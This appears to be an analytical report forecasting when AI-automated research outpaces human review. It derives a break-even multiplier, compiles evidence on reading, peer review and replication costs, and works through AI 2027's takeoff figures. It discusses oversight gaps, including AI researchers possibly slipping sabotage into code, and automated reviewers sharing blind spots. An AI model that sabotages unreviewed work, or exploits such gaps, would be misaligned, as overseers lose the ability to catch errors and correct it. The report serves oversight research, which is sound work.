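# Forecasting how fast automated AI research outruns human review

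## Comparing research produced with research checked

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems by proposing ideas, writing the code that tests them, running the experiments and interpreting the results. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies already use their own best models to build better ones and hand over new kinds of task with each generation. The workshop participants disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off, but they expected human oversight to decline because automated research would leave fewer outputs that people can follow and less time to review them.

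Suppose a laboratory's AI systems do research all month. To estimate how much of it the laboratory's people can check, we need to measure the output and the checking in the same unit. The natural unit is the researcher-year, the work one full-time human researcher does in a year.

### How AI research is done, and what automating it means

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and choose which to test. They design an experiment, which largely means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run it, sometimes across many machines at once, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggests the next idea. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model will learn faster if it sees its training data in a different order. She writes a script that trains two small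 models, one with each order, runs it overnight and compares the models' scores in the morning.

Toner and colleagues split AI research by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and allocate computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and look for bugs. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with the engineering.

Automation ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot for hypotheses to full automation, in which teams of artificial researchers carry out every stage. Under partial automation, people stay involved but their job changes. Chan and colleagues suggest that human effort could move towards verifying that AI systems designed and ran the experiments correctly.

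*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's family of models, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing what to work on. As Anthropic's staff pushed more code through the organisation, human code review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic treats this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole.

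### Two measures of output

The obvious way to measure what AI researchers produce is to count their labour. Multiply the number of copies running by the speed of each relative to a human, by the quality of its work relative to a typical staff member's, and by the longer working week (168 hours against 40, a factor of 4.2). The product is the number of human researchers the copies stand in for. Dividing by 12 gives researcher-years per month:

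$$\text{labour per month} = \frac{\text{copies} \times \text{speed} \times \text{quality} \times (168/40)}{12}$$

A thousand copies that work at twice human speed and half human quality would supply 350 researcher-years of labour a month, against 83 from a human staff of 1,000. Speed and quality cancel, so the difference comes entirely from the copies' longer working week. The labour multiplier, meaning the labour of the copies divided by that of the human staff, is 4.2. Some forecasts state speed as tasks finished per calendar day, which already includes the longer week, so it should not be counted again. Quality is the least reliable part of this calculation. The formula treats a hundred copies that each do 1% as well as a good researcher as equal to one good researcher, which is probably wrong.

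Labour is also only an input. The usual measure of what comes out is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined for the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional but detailed account of how AI might develop. Call it $m$. It is the number of weeks a company would need, without help from any AI system newer than 2024, to improve its algorithms as much as it does in one week with that help. Computing hardware stays roughly fixed in the comparison. If $m$ is 5, the company gets five weeks of progress in one. A staff of $N$ would need $m$ months to match one month of AI-aided work, so the progress-equivalent output, in researcher-years per month, is

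$$\frac{mN}{12}$$

For 1,000 staff and a multiplier of 5, that comes to 417.

Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that $m$ multiplies the staff a company would have had if AI had automated nothing, not its current human labour, so a company that lays off half its researchers does not halve $N$. The multiplier also applies to time rather than headcount, because 5,000 people working for one month would make less progress than 1,000 people working for five months.

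Research labour can grow much faster than research progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland put $m$ at 25 for an AI workforce 30 times as large as the human staff and 30 times as fast, so 900 times the labour, before any adjustment for quality, produces 25 times the progress. Part of the gap comes from waiting for experiments, which do not run faster when an AI system writes the code faster. Computing power is also limited, so a researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much of it for each hour of her own work. Each extra parallel worker adds less than the last, and copies of one model may share blind spots. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has an overlapping list of possible bottlenecks, including computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers, and human labour wherever AI can do only part of the research. How much these limits slow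 progress is an open question, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

The right measure of research output depends on why a company is checking it. A company that wants to know whether its findings are true can mostly ignore failed and duplicated experiments, so progress-equivalent output is a fair guide to how much it has to check. If it fears that an AI system might slip errors or sabotage into its code, it has to check the discarded work too, and the amount of checking depends on total labour. Progress-equivalent output is usually much lower than labour, so a company whose reviewers can't keep up with it is very unlikely to keep up with the labour.

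Lines of code are a third possible measure, but a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Someone still has to review the extra code, even if productivity rose by less.

### Checking cost and the break-even multiplier

The formulas in this comparison are simple bookkeeping made for this purpose, not based on any published model. Their results are only as accurate as the inputs.

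Let $c$ be the human time needed to check a piece of research, as a share of the time a person would need to produce it. If a project would take a person 100 days and a reviewer needs ten days to check it, $c$ is 10%. Only human time counts, so an AI tool that saves the reviewer time lowers $c$. Let $f$ be the share of output that people have to check, and $R$ the number of full-time reviewers.

The laboratory turns out $mN/12$ researcher-years of progress-equivalent output in a month. Checking the share $f$ of it takes $f \cdot c \cdot mN/12$ researcher-years of human time, and the reviewers have $R/12$ to give. Setting these equal and solving for $m$ gives the break-even multiplier:

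$$m^{*} = \frac{R}{f \cdot c \cdot N}$$

Above this threshold, the reviewers can't keep up and unchecked work accumulates every month. The same calculation gives the review capacity, $R/(12c)$, which is the number of researcher-years of work the reviewers can check in a month at that depth.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers: a laboratory with a staff of 1,000 in which people must check everything ($f = 1$).

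| Checking cost | Break-even multiplier, 200 reviewers | Break-even multiplier, all 1,000 staff reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 1 |

In the 100% row, checking takes as long as doing the work, as it might when a reviewer rebuilds an experiment from nothing. The break-even of 0.2 means that 200 reviewers could check only a fifth of what 1,000 people produce unaided, so review at that depth would fall short even without AI. In the last column, where everybody reviews, the formula reduces to $1/c$. This is a strange ceiling, because nobody would be left to choose the research questions and the AI systems would have to sustain the multiplier alone.

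The answer depends mostly on $c$. Suppose an analyst puts it at 1% and the truth is 10%. The break-even multiplier is then a tenth of what she thought, a difference of 3.3 doublings of $m$ (since $2^{3.3} \approx 10$). If $m$ doubles every four months, the crossing comes about 13 months earlier than she predicted. The four-month figure is an assumption. Anthropic gives roughly that doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete, but $m$ may not grow at the same rate. If $m$ doubled once a year, the same mistake would put her prediction off by 40 months.

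Changing any of the other terms by the same factor has as large an effect as changing the checking effort, but those terms can't vary as much. Doubling the number of reviewers doubles $m$, which delays the point where output outruns review by four months on the faster assumption, and a company can do that only a few times before it runs out of staff. Checking a random tenth of the output instead of all of it delays that point by 13 months but leaves nine tenths unread. The checking effort for the same piece of work could plausibly range from 1% of the effort of producing it, for a quick read, to 100%, for a full rebuild.

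Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built an economic theory on a closely related contrast in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the human time needed to verify the result limits how far the cost of verification can fall. As a result, the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to verify widens. They observe that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Judging a month-long research project takes far longer.

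They also warn against using AI to verify AI, arguing that correlated blind spots produce false confidence. If they are right, some of the fall in $c$ that a laboratory gets from automated reviewers will be illusory, because the checks will be shallower as well as taking fewer human hours.

Treating the checking cost $c$ as a constant would be a mistake. If it halved each time the progress multiplier $m$ doubled, with $f$, $R$ and $N$ unchanged, the reviewers would never fall behind. So the claim that automated research will outrun human review depends on $c$ falling more slowly than $m$ rises. People who expect little from automation can reject that claim without any view on $c$. Toner and colleagues describe one scenario in which the productivity boost goes to 10, then 100, then 1,000, which would pass every break-even multiplier in the table. In another, tasks that AI cannot do hold progress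 to a manageable pace, so $m$ might never reach the break-even. In a third, researchers keep discovering new work that only humans can do, which would preserve their jobs but leave them less time for reviewing.

### The oversight gap

A laboratory that passes its break-even multiplier can hold work until reviewers have checked it, in which case human review caps the pace and $m$ stops rising, or it can go ahead with unchecked work.

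The terms used below come from Chan and colleagues (March 2026). They define oversight as someone understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. They distinguish oversight demand (how much the research needs), oversight capacity (how much the organisation could provide) and achieved oversight (how much it does provide). The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight. The formula uses achieved oversight rather than capacity because an organisation can have the people and tools and still skip the work, out of haste or to save money.

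In the hypothetical laboratory, with 200 reviewers, a checking-time ratio of 10% and a multiplier of 5, demand is 42 researcher-years of checking time a month and capacity is 17. If the reviewers spend only half their time reviewing, they provide 8. The gap is then 33, of which 25 would remain even if they reviewed full time and 8 comes from the choice to use only half their time for reviewing.

Oversight involves more than hours of reviewing, but the formula can account for most of the influences that Chan and colleagues list. Faster AI researchers increase $m$ by generating more experiments, code and decisions to review. $c$ rises when results use unfamiliar mathematics, or when people lose the close knowledge of a codebase that comes from writing it. Better monitoring tools lower $c$, and the extensive logs that AI systems leave behind might too. If companies respond to automation by employing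 fewer researchers, $R$ shrinks. More reliable AI systems would justify a smaller $f$. The formula accounts less well for the stakes of each decision, because a mistake in a project that leads to a much more powerful model may take no longer to check than any other mistake, even though catching it matters far more.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. In this report's terms, $m$ would cross the break-even while $c$ is still modest. They base this partly on testimony from inside the companies, quoting Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive, and that he himself barely looks at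 raw code any more. We count ability as part of capacity and will as part of oversight achieved, but can't tell from his statement how much of the loss is due to each.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, predicts that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. The prediction assumes, among other conditions, an open population of submitters who can easily expand their output. That describes a journal or a conference better than a laboratory, whose managers decide how many AI researchers to run and could run fewer. They may be unwilling to do so while competitors are working at the same frontier. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push companies to automate as fast as they can.

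Companies could measure much of this. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that include using software to track how many hours researchers spend reviewing AI output, and running retrospective studies to record which outputs had defects, how serious the defects were and what kind of review each output had received. Together these would show how much oversight a company achieves and how much gets past it. Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures lag behind events, which Chan and colleagues concede for many of their metrics. Bodkin and colleagues also object that none of the measures comes with a value at which a company should stop. The break-even multiplier doesn't provide one either, because it only marks where the shortfall begins. How large a shortfall is tolerable depends on the possible effects of the unchecked research.

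## How much people can read, review and replicate

Most of the data for estimating the ratio of checking time to research time is about published papers. We guess that a typical machine learning paper takes six researcher-months, or 960 hours at 160 hours a month. This is equivalent to four authors each spending a quarter of their time on it for half a year. Every ratio below would double if the true average were three researcher-months, and halve if it were twelve.

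A paper is also easier to check than most of what a laboratory produces, because its authors wrote it for others to read. Logs, internal notes and half-finished code probably take longer to check for the same amount of research, so the estimates below are likely too low for them.

### Reading

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies of silent reading with 18,573 participants. It found that the average adult reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, and that most adults read at between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a paper totaling 8,000 words, including the relevant parts of its appendix, would take about 34 minutes to read.

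Skimming is faster than reading. The reading researcher Ronald Carver put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. At those rates, the same paper would take 18 minutes to skim and 12 to scan. Brysbaert doubts that readers have distinct "gears" of this kind and accepts only the difference between reading and scanning. Someone who skims a paper learns what it claims but very little about whether the claims are true.

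Technical text is slower to read, partly because its words are longer. Many AI researchers also read in a second language, which slows them further. Brysbaert's participants were mostly undergraduates reading for comprehension or pleasure, and he left out studies of proofreading. But he describes some old speed tests that come closer to checking, in which students marked a word that spoiled the sense of each short paragraph. They read about 309 words a minute when the paragraphs were easy. On the Minnesota test, which used college-level text, students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Harder text and less obvious errors probably both contributed to the slower speeds.

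At 130 words a minute, the 8,000-word paper takes just over an hour to read, not counting time spent working through equations or comparing tables with the text. Three hours seems a reasonable upper limit for one careful reading, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Papers written by AI systems may take even longer to review. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which AI agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. The submissions' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". Two papers are weak evidence, and developers could train later models to write more clearly.

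### Peer review

In peer review, a few researchers in the field judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) collects three surveys of how long a review takes. Two gave averages of 6 and 8.5 hours, and the third gave a median of 5. *The political economy of academic publishing* reports 7.35 hours among Austrian social scientists. Reviewers estimated all these times themselves, and Aczel and colleagues chose six hours as their figure partly because people tend to overestimate how much they work. A six-hour review takes 0.6% as much work as the paper itself.

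A paper usually gets several reviews. At ICLR, one of the three main machine learning conferences alongside NeurIPS and ICML, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for 19,525 valid submissions (ICLR, 2026). That is about four reviews for each paper that the organisers didn't reject on procedural grounds. Four reviews take 24 hours, or 2.5% of the time it takes to produce a paper. Reviewing for the whole conference took about 240 researcher-years.

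Aczel and colleagues estimate that reviewers for journals worldwide spent 131 million hours on 21.8 million reviews in 2020. They convert this to almost 15,000 years by counting 24 hours of labour a day. At 1,920 working hours a year, it comes to about 68,000 researcher-years.

Submissions to machine learning conferences have grown very fast. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that ICLR submissions rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, an increase of 45% a year. The encyclopedia entry *International Conference on Machine Learning* lists 12,107 submissions to ICML in 2025 and 23,918 in 2026, though ICML (2026) gives 24,661 for 2026. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and recruited about 20,500 reviewers. Su and Su, ICML's integrity chairs, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly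 than submissions.

Some reviewers have responded by handing the work to AI. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that AI systems wrote 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text. Such software sometimes mistakes human writing for AI writing, and the reverse. If the estimate is about right, and the people who submitted those reviews did no checking themselves, the human reviewing time per paper was closer to 19 hours than 24.

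*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 authors who were required to review for it had broken its rules on using language models. ICML allows some reviewers to use them when a paper's authors consent, so 398 is not the total number of reviewers who used AI.

### How reliable a review is

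NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Two committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers by lottery would have disagreed on about 35%, so the real ones did only modestly better than chance. In 2021, the conference repeated the experiment on 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them and estimates that a second run of the process would change about half of the list of accepted papers.

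These experiments measure how often reviewers agree on which papers to accept, and much of that judgment is taste. Two reviewers can agree that a proof is correct but disagree about whether it is important. So the disagreement rate doesn't estimate how many errors reviewers miss, and a laboratory that asked reviewers only whether a result was true might get more consistent answers.

Other evidence also suggests that reviewers miss a lot. Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* quotes a reviewer of a paper that ICML highlighted in 2026: "I did not check all the proofs carefully." AI agents later found that one term in the paper's proof was wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. If research reviewers behave the same way,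 a laboratory that asks the same people for twice as many reviews will get shallower ones.

### Rerunning the code

A reviewer who reruns a paper's code can catch errors that don't show up in the text. Most of the elapsed time is spent running the code. The reviewer's own time goes into installing the right software, finding missing files and comparing the output with the paper. Good timings are hard to find, so the range used here, one to five working days (8 to 40 hours), is an assumption. It puts checking time at 0.8% to 4% of a 1,000-hour baseline.

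A reviewer can rerun an experiment only if the authors have released the necessary materials. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Developers released code for 83% of the systems, but released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A company checking its own AI researchers can require them to keep these records, so it should be at the lower end of the range more often than an outside reviewer.

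In a trial run by alphaXiv, a platform for discussing scientific papers, AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 manuscripts in 12 weeks and criticised one another's work. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, reports that when important criticisms were tested by running the code and comparing the data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. The underlying study has not been peer reviewed. Critics had already singled out these cases, so the error rate across all 936 manuscripts can't be inferred from them. The result does suggest that having AI systems read each other's papers is a poor substitute for running the experiments.

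### Rebuilding from scratch

The most demanding check is to rebuild the experiment without the original code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of whether AI agents can replicate machine learning papers, also measured how well people do this. The test breaks each replication into many small requirements and gives partial credit. People with machine learning PhDs attempted three of the papers, and the best of three attempts at each averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work.

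The best of three skilled people completed less than half of a replication in 48 hours, or 5% of the assumed 960. At that rate, a full replication would have taken 116 hours, or 12%. The remaining requirements are probably harder than the ones met first, so 12% is better treated as a lower limit. The upper limit is around 100%, when the reviewer has to solve most of the problems solved in the original work, but it could be higher if the paper leaves out something essential.

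The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. After eight years it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough for the team to design a protocol from the paper alone, so they had to ask the original authors, many of whom gave little help. Missing details hold up AI researchers in the same way, but eight years is a poor guide to how long they would need, because they mostly don't have to obtain cells and animals and wait for them to grow.

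AI agents have become better at replicating papers since *PaperBench*. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to do this. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen in training. An automated judge scored the replications, and Hughes reports that it agreed with human assessments. Better agents would reduce the time people spend on each replication, provided that people can trust the verdict without redoing the work.

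In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, Briggs expects automation to help least with replication on new data. He is writing about social science, where collecting new data means running a survey or going into the field. He expects AI to make it much easier to check whether a claim is coherent and whether the authors tested it properly, since both tasks mostly involve existing information. In AI research, the nearest equivalent to fieldwork is a large training run, and a reviewer who repeats one takes up computing power that the laboratory could have used for new experiments.

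### The mass check of ICML papers

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised an attempt to reproduce the papers at that year's ICML. The primary account is Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers, about a third of those accepted, and filed 6,816 logbooks.

AI systems did most of the work of reproducing the papers. Hugging Face (2026) told participants to pick a paper, assign a coding agent to it and publish the resulting logbook, which an automated judge then checked. Participants could steer the agents as closely as they liked. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a set of instructions written for the agents.

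The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested, and in 242 papers independent teams got conflicting results. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because the authors had not released what the agents needed or because the agents ran only small-scale tests.

The 23% includes contested claims, and reviewers later disproved some of the supposed falsifications, so it is not an estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong. Participants chose which papers to test, and Hugging Face awarded two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification but only one for a small-scale test, which gave participants a reason to claim a definite result. But researchers confirmed errors in several of their own papers and began correcting them. The confirmed errors included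 a flawed theorem and a program that optimised a different quantity from the one in the paper.

Assuming six months per paper, the participants covered about 1,100 researcher-years of work in 19 days. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who came second, recalculated the leaderboard and found that the winner had filed 363 logbooks. Even working around the clock, the winner could have spent at most 75 minutes on each, or 0.13% of the six months' working time. At that rate, having an agent try to reproduce a paper takes less human time than reading it carefully. But the 242 conflicts and the disproved falsifications mean that somebody still has to go through the verdicts, and Abid concludes that people are needed to spot flawed assumptions and interpret results. How long that takes is unknown. If it takes a day for each disputed paper and a quarter of papers are disputed, the average checking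 time rises to about 0.3%. If people have to verify every logbook, checking could take almost as long as rerunning the code themselves.

### How fast review capacity can grow

Researchers could review many more papers than they do now at the depth of ordinary peer review. In *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?*, Hahnel imagines publications growing tenfold in five years, which would require 200 to 300 million reviews a year. He argues that the world's researchers could not keep up even if they did nothing else, but his own figures don't support this. He counts about 20 million active researchers, so 300 million reviews would be 15 each. At six hours a review, that is 90 hours a year, or less than 5% of a working year.

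Researchers currently spend much less time than that on reviewing. Aczel and colleagues estimate that the average reviewer writes 4.73 reviews a year, which takes about 28 hours. In 2019 the Austrian social scientists each received about 16.7 requests and wrote 7.55 reviews, so they turned down or ignored more than half. ICML now requires many of its authors to review and may reject all the papers of anyone who fails in that duty. The best quarter of its reviewers attend for free. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces an official track for reproducibility work, which gives researchers more reason to do checks that seldom help their careers.

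A company can find willing reviewers more easily, because it can pay people to review full time. At six hours per review, one person could write 320 a year, though it is less clear that they could keep up the quality. Aczel and colleagues mention that some people complete over a thousand reviews a year. At six hours each, that would take more than 16 hours every day, so these reviewers must be spending far less time on each paper. The longest study in Brysbaert's collection had people read for 80 minutes in each of five conditions, which provides little evidence on whether anyone can check research carefully all day for months.

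Training new reviewers is slow. A doctorate takes around five years, and if the progress multiplier doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold by the time a student starting today finished. Scott adds that people learn to judge research by doing it under supervision. If AI agents take over the routine research that students learn from, fewer people may become good enough to check it.

*Flow-by-Flow* proves that if the reviewing load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial surplus. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. If all 20 million of Hahnel's researchers reviewed full time, they could write about 290 times as many reviews as journals received in 2020, which is roughly eight doublings. After that,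 only reducing the effort each check takes or checking a smaller share of the work would help.

The table shows the human hours needed for each depth of checking relative to the hours of work behind a paper, assumed to be 960. The last column applies the break-even formula to a laboratory with 200 reviewers for a staff of 1,000, where people check everything. The timings for rerunning code and the upper limits for careful reading and rebuilding are assumptions.

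| Depth of checking | Human hours per paper | Checking cost | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming | 0.2–0.3 | 0.02–0.03% | 640–960 |
| Careful reading | 0.6–3 | 0.06–0.3% | 64–320 |
| One peer review | 5–8.5 | 0.5–0.9% | 23–38 |
| Four peer reviews | 20–34 | 2–3.5% | 6–10 |
| Rerunning supplied code | 8–40 | 0.8–4% | 5–24 |
| Rebuilding from scratch | 116–960 | 12–100% | 0.2–1.7 |

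## AI 2027: from copies and speed to researcher-years

Whether reviewers can keep up at any of these depths depends on how high the progress multiplier goes. In AI 2027, published in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors forecast how high it would go and when. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as AI systems take over its research. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for the scenario's first milestone a year and a half later, and in December they published a new model.

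### Four milestones

The speedups come from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. They ask how quickly its AI would improve from there through three more levels if the company got no more computing power for training. A superhuman coder does all the programming, but people still choose the experiments. A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work. Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

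| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

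AI 2027 gets its dates by estimating how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, then simulating the same progress with a speed multiplier that rises along the way. The median estimates without AI help are 4, 19 and 95 years. There is also a 15% chance in the forecast that the first superhuman coder is already good at the rest of the job, in which case the first step takes no time. The three medians add up to 118 years of work without AI help, which takes about 13 months in the forecast. Adding medians gives only a rough total, and the 80% interval for the last step alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

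### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 comes from a breakdown of the ways faster coding would change research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding goes about 100 times faster. That doesn't help much on its own, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and work out what the results mean. Most of the gain comes from using computing power better. A company normally spreads its chips over several projects, since one team's chips would otherwise sit idle while the team wrote code. If code takes almost no time to write, the company can give all its chips to its most important project for a while. They guess that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

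Teams could also run smaller experiments (a factor of 1.2 to 2), waste less computing power by catching bugs early and stopping failed runs (1.2 to 2), and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one model may share blind spots, which multiplies the total by 0.8 to 1. Together, the factors give 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and the forecast's final estimate is 5.

AI 2027 also extends this breakdown to the superhuman AI researcher, which gives an estimate of 417. It treats that as too high and relies on surveys instead. It acknowledges that the estimate of 5 may also be too high, because it came from the same method.

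One of the two survey-based estimates begins by supposing that every researcher at the company works 30 times faster with the same computing power. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and their median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier companies, whose research needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (The formula in their footnote gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.) They guess that 30 times as many workers would triple the 7. Making every worker as good as the company's best multiplies the total by another 2.5, which they derived from the answers of eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Shared blind spots then cut the total roughly in half. The result is 26, with a 90% interval from 8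 to 139.

The other estimate uses an earlier report, in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies were asked to imagine 30 copies of each colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average because software accounts for only about half of AI progress, so it would have to speed up more to produce the same overall gain. They then applied the same factor of 2.5 for quality, which brought the estimate to 24.

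They were surprised that the two estimates agreed so closely. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of only eight people.

The later multipliers are extrapolations. The survey of eight suggested that better choice of experiments alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as productive as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. For artificial superintelligence, AI 2027 multiplies by a further 8, which it describes as a rough estimate.

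### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

A superhuman AI researcher, as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, must be cheap enough for the company to run 30 agents for every human researcher on 5% of its computing power. Each agent must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best researcher. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 agents doing the work of 900,000 people, which in researcher-years of labour a month is

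$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 30 \times 30}{12} = 75{,}000$$

The multiplier is 25, so the progress-equivalent output is

$$\frac{25 \times 1{,}000}{12} \approx 2{,}083$$

The company gets one researcher-year of progress for every 36 researcher-years of labour.

Most of the loss comes from adding workers rather than speeding them up. In the estimate that gave 26, making researchers 30 times faster yields a factor of 7, while having 30 times as many yields only 3. The extra workers would watch experiments as they run, argue about what the results mean and plan the next experiment more carefully.

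The figure of 75,000 probably understates the labour. In a footnote, the forecasters say they remembered only afterwards that AI systems don't need to sleep, which arguably makes them 60 or 100 times as fast as people rather than 30. Lifland would therefore raise the factor of 7 to about 10, but Kokotajlo would keep it at 7. The agents are also as good as the company's best researcher, so each year of their labour is worth more than a typical researcher-year.

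In the scenario, the superhuman coder is a model called Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it in March 2027, which AI 2027 treats as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast. That is 125,000 coder-years of labour a month. The takeoff forecast estimates that 50,000 is about 30 times the number of researchers OpenBrain will have, which implies a human staff of around 1,700. The scenario's progress multiplier is 4, so the progress-equivalent output is about 560 researcher-years a month, or 333 for a staff of 1,000. Each researcher-year of progress takes about 225 coder-years of labour, because coding is only part of research and extra coding soon stops helping.

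The number of coders is also uncertain. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say each superhuman coder uses the equivalent of about eight copies of Agent-3. If so, 200,000 copies would make 25,000 coders and provide half as much labour. The multiplier would probably change very little, since extra coders add so little to it.

### Copies and token speeds in 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, estimated how many copies OpenBrain could run if it used 6% of its computing power for automated research.

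| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 4 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million | 10 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 50 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million | 2,000 |

These numbers of copies are higher than those in AI 2027 because a company can run more copies if each runs more slowly. On 1,000 of the specialised chips that Dean expects in 2027, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350, but the faster option would produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. The scenario's 200,000 copies in March think 30 times as fast as a person. AI 2027 puts human thinking at ten words a second, so each copy produces about 400 tokens a second, and together they produce 80 million. Dean's 300,000 slower copies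 produce a similar total, 69 million tokens a second.

Dean's multipliers differ from those in the takeoff forecast because Dean gives one figure for each quarter, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland give the multiplier of a system that has just reached each milestone. Systems keep improving between milestones, so the 10 in the second quarter belongs to a superhuman coder that is partway to becoming a superhuman AI researcher, and the 50 in the third quarter belongs to a superhuman AI researcher whose multiplier is already well past 25.

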